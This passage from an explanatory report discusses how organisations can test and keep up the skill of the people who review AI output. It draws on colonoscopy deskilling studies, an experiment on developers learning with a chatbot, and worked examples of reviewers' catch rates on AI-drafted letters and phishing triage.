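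The evidence supports Green's doubt about reviewers' ability, but it doesn't show that review is always useless. Hotline staff in Allegheny County recognised many serious cases despite misleadingly low risk scores, while most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm. Since ability varies so much between jobs, evidence from one workplace can't show that reviewers in another are competent.

### Testing a reviewer

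The housing office could test an officer with 200 letters whose correct answers it already knows. Suppose 140 are correct and 60 contain one error each, copied from mistakes that the drafting tool has made before. The officer objects to seven of the correct letters, a false-objection rate of 5%, and gets these results on the others:

| Type of error | Letters | Caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
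| Wrong sum | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| Invented court ruling | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| Missing right of appeal | 20 | 4 | 20% |
| All errors | 60 | 36 | 60% |

The overall catch rate of 60% applies only to this mixture of errors. Suppose 1,000 real drafts contain ten wrong sums, ten invented rulings and 30 missing rights of appeal. This officer would catch about 22 of the 50 errors, or 44%. A colleague who caught 20% of the wrong sums, 70% of the invented rulings and 90% of the omissions would also score 60% on the test but catch 36 of the 50, or 72%. The office should therefore weight each result by how often the tool makes that kind of mistake and how much harm it does.

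Short tests are unreliable. If passing requires catching eight errors out of ten, a reviewer who normally catches 60% still has about a 17% chance of passing, and one who normally catches 90% has a 7% chance of failing. Even 20 letters of each type give only a rough estimate. An officer who catches 18 of 20 wrong sums could plausibly have a true catch rate from 68% to 99%. That estimate is precise enough to show the officer is better at sums than at omissions, but not to rank two good officers.

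At six minutes a letter, the test would take 20 hours. The office could save most of that time by placing the 60 wrong letters among the officer's ordinary work over several months, with a safeguard to stop any from reaching a tenant. A colleague would check each objection to a genuine letter, so the office could measure the false-objection rate without the 140 correct test letters.

Failing one part of the test needn't disqualify anybody. The officer in the table could keep checking sums while a colleague checks for omissions, or could use a list of required contents and retake the part on omissions. The office should also test officers without the tool from time to time, because even good reviewers can lose the skill.

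### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a study that Sánchez describes, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for such a loss at four endoscopy centres in Poland. Nineteen experienced physicians performed colonoscopies without AI in the three months before the centres introduced detection software and in the three months after, when the software was in use for other patients. The physicians found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 unaided examinations before the introduction and in 22.4% of the 648 afterwards. The fall was plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, and a difference remained after statistical adjustment.

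The study was observational, so the software may not have caused the fall. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or detection may have changed with the season or for some other reason. Data from similar centres that never introduced the software would have helped rule out some of these explanations.

A Norwegian trial found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 physicians through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had detection software, while they used it, and after they stopped. They counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. (A polyp is a growth in the bowel, and an adenoma is one type.)

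| Physicians | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided results changed significantly. For the inexperienced physicians, the apparent rise from 31.9% to 36.3% almost disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish physicians were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, but the Norwegian physicians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The Norwegian trial also can't rule out a lasting loss, because its plausible range for the experienced physicians includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Those physicians found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have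 relied on it enough to lose skill.

### Developers learning with AI help

Physicians in both studies already knew how to perform a colonoscopy. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested what happens when people learn something new with AI. In the study, 52 software developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used. All of them could search the web, and half also had a chatbot running GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution. Both groups then took a quiz without AI.

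The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67% (InfoQ, 2026). The AI group finished about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although four of the 26 developers without AI ran out of time on the second task. Quiz scores differed most on questions about finding and diagnosing faults, the skill closest to reviewing code.

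Shen and Tamkin think people learned by making errors and fixing them themselves. The typical developer without AI ran into three errors, and the typical developer with AI ran into one. How people used the chatbot also seemed to matter:

| Use of the chatbot | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
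| Repeatedly had it check or fix code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. But they chose how to use the chatbot, so they may have been more interested in learning. An employer can't assume that telling everybody to ask for explanations would raise scores to that level. Retyping the chatbot's code by hand gave no clear advantage over pasting it.

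The experiment lasted about an hour and didn't measure what people remembered later. The developers received a flat fee and instructions to work fast, which gave them little reason to study the library. Anthropic, the AI company behind the research, calls them mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. The results therefore apply more to people learning a new tool than to people learning a new profession.

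Developers often report learning from AI. In a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft, *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026), 36.9% described doing work previously beyond their reach. Such answers can't show what they could now do alone. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), controlled experiments repeatedly find that AI improves immediate performance but leaves later unaided ability unchanged or lower, and the results depend heavily on how people use it. Workplace records mostly capture what people produce with AI, not what they could do without it, so a widespread loss of learning remains unproven.

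### Where later reviewers come from

Today's experienced reviewers mostly learned to judge cases by handling them without AI. Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automated plants were relying on the skills of operators who had once controlled them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) makes the same argument about classifying bone marrow cells. If AI handles the routine cells, pathologists see less of the normal range and may lose the fluency they need to recognise its mistakes. Gitau offers no data on this, but the concern is plausible because hospitals want these tools partly to relieve a shortage of experts.

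Phishing triage could create this problem. In Microsoft's trial, the agent flagged five emails in each queue, and four of them were attacks. A new analyst who sees only flagged emails gets little practice with the odd but harmless messages that make up most of the original queue. The company may not notice for years, because its experienced analysts still know what harmless mail looks like. When they leave, their successors will have to judge the agent's hardest cases without having practiced on easier ones.

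Regular unaided practice is the most obvious way to keep the skill. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that was impossible. But the Polish physicians averaged 34 unaided colonoscopies each in the three months after AI arrived, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, mixing some unaided cases into the week isn't enough by itself. Employers would also have to make sure the practice is unaided. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, 35% and about 25% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

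Rotation would move staff between periods of work with and without AI. The Norwegian trial is the closest to a test of this, and it showed no clear loss of skill, which is mildly encouraging. But every physician went through the periods in the same order, and nobody used AI throughout for comparison. A proper trial would randomly assign some reviewers to a rotation and others to continuous AI use, then test everyone without AI before and after.

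Newcomers could also train with AI from the start. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that physicians who trained with detection software scored better on quality measures in later colonoscopies. The study compared only six physicians, using existing records, so differences in talent could explain the result. In a Norwegian trial, detection software helped inexperienced physicians find more polyps while they used it but didn't clearly improve their later unaided work. About 17 months passed between the trial's first and last periods, and it had no conventionally trained group, so it can't show whether the physicians would have improved more without the software.

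Newcomers could also practice on the random sample of closed cases that a company needs anyway to measure what its agent misses, judging each case without seeing the verdict. None of these studies tested this approach. If 2.7% of the agent's "harmless" verdicts are wrong, as estimated earlier for Microsoft's real queue, an analyst who reads 50 closed emails a week will see about 70 missed attacks and about 2,500 harmless messages in a year. An experienced analyst would have to supply the correct answers, so the company should start this training while it still has people who learned the work without AI.
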